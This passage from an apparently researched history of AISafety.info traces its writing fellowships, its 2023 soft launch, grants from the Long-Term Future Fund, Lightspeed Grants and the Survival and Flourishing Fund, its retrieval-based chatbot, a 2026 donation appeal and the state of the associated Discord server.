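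But those people had worked without pay. In the first round, they could have spent more than two weeks on the FAQ, and there were no prizes. The team was willing to consider people who had less time, but someone with a full-time job or small children would still have had less work to show. The write-a-thon improved this considerably by reducing the trial to three days and letting people who were busy that weekend use any three consecutive days beforehand. The prizes helped less, since they totaled $2,200, less than one fellow's monthly pay, and at most five people could win one.

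The timetable also favoured students, freelancers and people who were out of work, because few employees could leave a job so quickly. The organisers provisionally planned to tell applicants by 29 June whether they had a place, and the fellowship started four days later. Partial fellowships, which the team thought it could probably offer, would have suited some people with jobs. The number of applicants in either round is unknown, so the unpaid hours cannot be compared with the paid ones.

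### The soft launch and its audience

On 5 October 2023, three days after the second fellowship ended, the team presented AISafety.info to readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum. The team called this a soft launch because it wanted criticism before sending Miles's much larger YouTube audience to the site. It asked first for factual and logical mistakes, especially subtle ones, and then for important omissions and passages that were hard to understand. Readers could click a button beside any answer to comment directly on the document behind it. The team also offered calls to experts willing to advise on their subjects.

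The site had 280 live answers by then. That count does not show how many were accurate or how many the fellows wrote, since volunteers had been adding answers for well over a year before anyone was paid.

The only audience figure from this period comes from the comments on the Manifund appeal, where Rachel Weinberg asked how many people visited the site, how long they stayed, who they were and how it helped them. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, answered that the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days. He warned that this was a poor guide to the longer term, because the team had been improving the content and had made little effort to attract readers. The count excluded visitors from the soft launch and included anyone who opened a page and left at once. Kaas gave no figures for time spent on the site or for what visitors learned.

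The team said the project could fail if too few people used the site to justify its cost. It could also fail in a way that would look like success in a visitor count, because people might read the site and then make worse decisions, for instance if it convinced them that AI would be very powerful but not that it would be hard to align.

Kaas told Weinberg that a "hard launch" would follow, with a video for Miles's subscribers, but it probably didn't happen soon. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reporting on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to March 2024, noted that Miles had gone a year without a new video before releasing a very long one about the year's events in AI, in which he also explained why he had made so little. They did not connect this video with the FAQ, and it is not known whether Miles ever made one to launch the site. His videos typically got 100,000 to 200,000 views, so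 even an ordinary one could have brought the FAQ more attention than it got in that month of 2023.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid Miles for

The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Miles since before the server existed, at first entirely because of his videos. In 2020 it gave him $60,000 to make videos and to help AI safety organisations with communication and media. Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong developer who had experimented with eigenkarma, was also a manager of the Fund and wrote its explanation of the grant. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem and did not sacrifice accuracy for views. Average views per video had still risen about fivefold since an earlier grant, from roughly 20,000. Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had found it through Miles's channel.

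He did not mention a community, but the server was new at the time, if it existed at all. The March 2023 grant was for the fellowship alone. At some point between May 2023 and March 2024, the Fund awarded Miles $121,575 for a much wider range of work, including videos and podcasts, advice to researchers on explaining their work, "growing an online community to help newcomers get more involved", and the FAQ. About $71,000 was for Miles's stipend, and $50,000 was for contractors and other expenses.

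By then the Fund was knowingly paying for the community as well as the channel. Zhang and colleagues judged Miles's work outside YouTube less successful than his videos, though they admitted this was hard to assess because much of that work was private. The manager who had investigated the application still thought this other work was significantly better than the weakest projects the Fund was willing to support. The manager was assessing everything Miles did apart from the videos, including his private advice to researchers, rather than the server or the FAQ in particular.

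Habryka was more specific about the server when the Fund considered a separate grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group behind EigenKarma. He said that plex, who worked there, had been quite useful in moderating Miles's Discord, which he valued because it helped Miles's videos inform people about AI safety. This is the clearest evidence that plex moderated the server as well as coordinating work on the FAQ, and it comes from a grantmaker outside the project. But Habryka was arguing for the grant, and he gave no figures on what members later did.

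### Paying for the FAQ

By autumn 2023 the project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all for fellowships. Together, these grants of about $100,000 would pay for 13 places at $7,500 each, which is consistent with two fellowships of five or more people.

Lightspeed Grants, a programme funded largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had offered another $75,000 for a further fellowship, and it honoured the offer. A table published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which also advises Tallinn on grants, lists $99,000 from Lightspeed for "Stampy's AI Safety Info", including a first instalment of $75,000. It also lists $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info", with no stated purpose. When the team wrote the Manifund appeal, it had applied to Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay its developers but had not yet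 received a positive answer. The second entry may be the result of that application, but the table does not confirm this.

In October 2023 the team said it would soon announce a third fellowship, and people could apply through another write-a-thon, held from the 6th to the 9th of that month. There is less evidence about what happened afterwards. In about 2024, plex suggested that somebody could sponsor a distillation fellow to write for a related website on AI safety careers. Volunteers had made some progress on the site, plex wrote, but a full-time contractor would make it move much faster.

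The next grant was smaller. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the project $60,000 as a speculation grant, which is paid before the Fund's advisers have compared all the applicants. The advisers later recommended only $47,000, according to the Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The project kept the $60,000 but got nothing more from that round. The Fund's 2025 list of grants did not include the project.

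### The chatbot and the other projects

While the fellows wrote answers to common questions, some of the developers were building a chatbot for the many questions that were each too rare to justify a page. It was still a prototype at the time of the soft launch.

According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot first searches a selected collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question. A language model then summarizes these passages, and the site shows the summary with links to the sources. The model sometimes makes things up, so the team advises readers to check the links when in doubt.

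With the chatbot, the project returned to answering strangers' questions one at a time, as the Stampy bot had done in its first months. Server members had to approve the bot's replies with their stamps before it posted them. Nobody checks the chatbot's answers before the reader sees them, and the reader is often the person least able to spot a mistake.

Other volunteers contributed to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds and maintains websites and other shared tools for people in AI safety. By early 2024 it had worked on about 15 projects, including AISafety.info, a map of organisations in the field and a service for newcomers. Bryce Robertson was volunteering there full-time and wanted a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund's $99,330 grant offered a way to pay him, as it included $66,000 for stipends, enough for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers.

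The Fund's managers disagreed about whether the grant was a good use of money, and approved it by a vote. The manager who led the investigation strongly supported it. Habryka was also in favour, because he had heard from many people whom the group had helped in small ways. Two others who looked at it closely were not convinced. Some managers thought the group was trying to do too much, and worried that people who first encountered AI safety through its work might be unimpressed with the whole field.

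The worry about spreading too thin also applies to the FAQ, since plex was important to both and time spent on a map of organisations could not go into reviewing drafts. However, some of these sites share material, so an answer written for the FAQ can be used on another site without further work. The work also cost more than the grants covered. plex wrote on the EA Forum of having done such work "self-funded for quite a few years", and listed AISafety.info and AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, among the results.

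### "Stampy is about to die"

At some point the FAQ nearly ran out of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, AISafety.info's appeal on the donation site Every.org, opened by warning that Stampy was about to die. The project had cut its monthly spending from the usual $12,000 or so, roughly the cost of five fellows, to $6,000 and was working with a "skeleton crew". The team asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three or four months, so it evidently hoped to return to its usual spending.

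The appeal is undated but was online by May 2026. The shortage would fit the period after the 2024 grant, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave nothing to the project under the project's own name.

The team's plans had also changed since 2023. It promised that, whatever happened, it would finish a video with Miles and a better chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. With more money, it wanted to make further videos for Miles and short ones of its own, translate articles, hold outreach events and improve the chatbot further. The list ended with writing more articles, "of course", and the appeal did not mention fellowships.

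Very few people donated to the appeal. AISafety.info's donation page showed it at an earlier stage, with $375 from five supporters. By May 2026 it had reached $395, enough to keep the project going for about two days at the reduced rate of spending. One of the project's donors on the same site was a Richard Schwall, presumably the Rick Schwall who had paid for the first fellowship. He wrote that Miles's videos were important and that Stampy also looked promising.

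The money came from large funders instead. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two sets of grants to the project from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of $17,000 and $13,000 and the other of $64,000 and $68,000. The four grants total $162,000, and the list shows another $26,000 separately. These are recommendations, so the project may not yet have received all the money. The $162,000 would cover more than 13 months at $12,000 a month. The fund had planned to announce the year's recommendations in the autumn, so the relief probably came several months after the appeal had stalled.

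This leaves the project dependent on a few donors. Patrons had paid Miles directly, and at one time only patrons could join the server. But a public appeal for money for the FAQ raised only about 1% of its goal. That may be mainly because few people saw it, since there is no sign that Miles promoted it to his subscribers.

### The server in 2026

The server did not depend on these grants in the same way, since members can talk to each other without being paid. *Communities*, a directory of AI safety groups last updated on 30 March 2026, lists it first and rates it "very active", its highest rating. The entry describes it as the Discord server for Miles's YouTube channel, where people discuss AI safety and work on the content and development of AISafety.info. The server was therefore still serving both of its early uses in 2026, at about the time the FAQ was short of money.

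Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains the directory, shares people with the server. It did not favour its own Discord server, which it rated only "active". But it gave dozens of other groups the top rating and did not publish member or message counts, so the entry doesn't show whether the server had grown since 2023 or how many members still worked on the FAQ.
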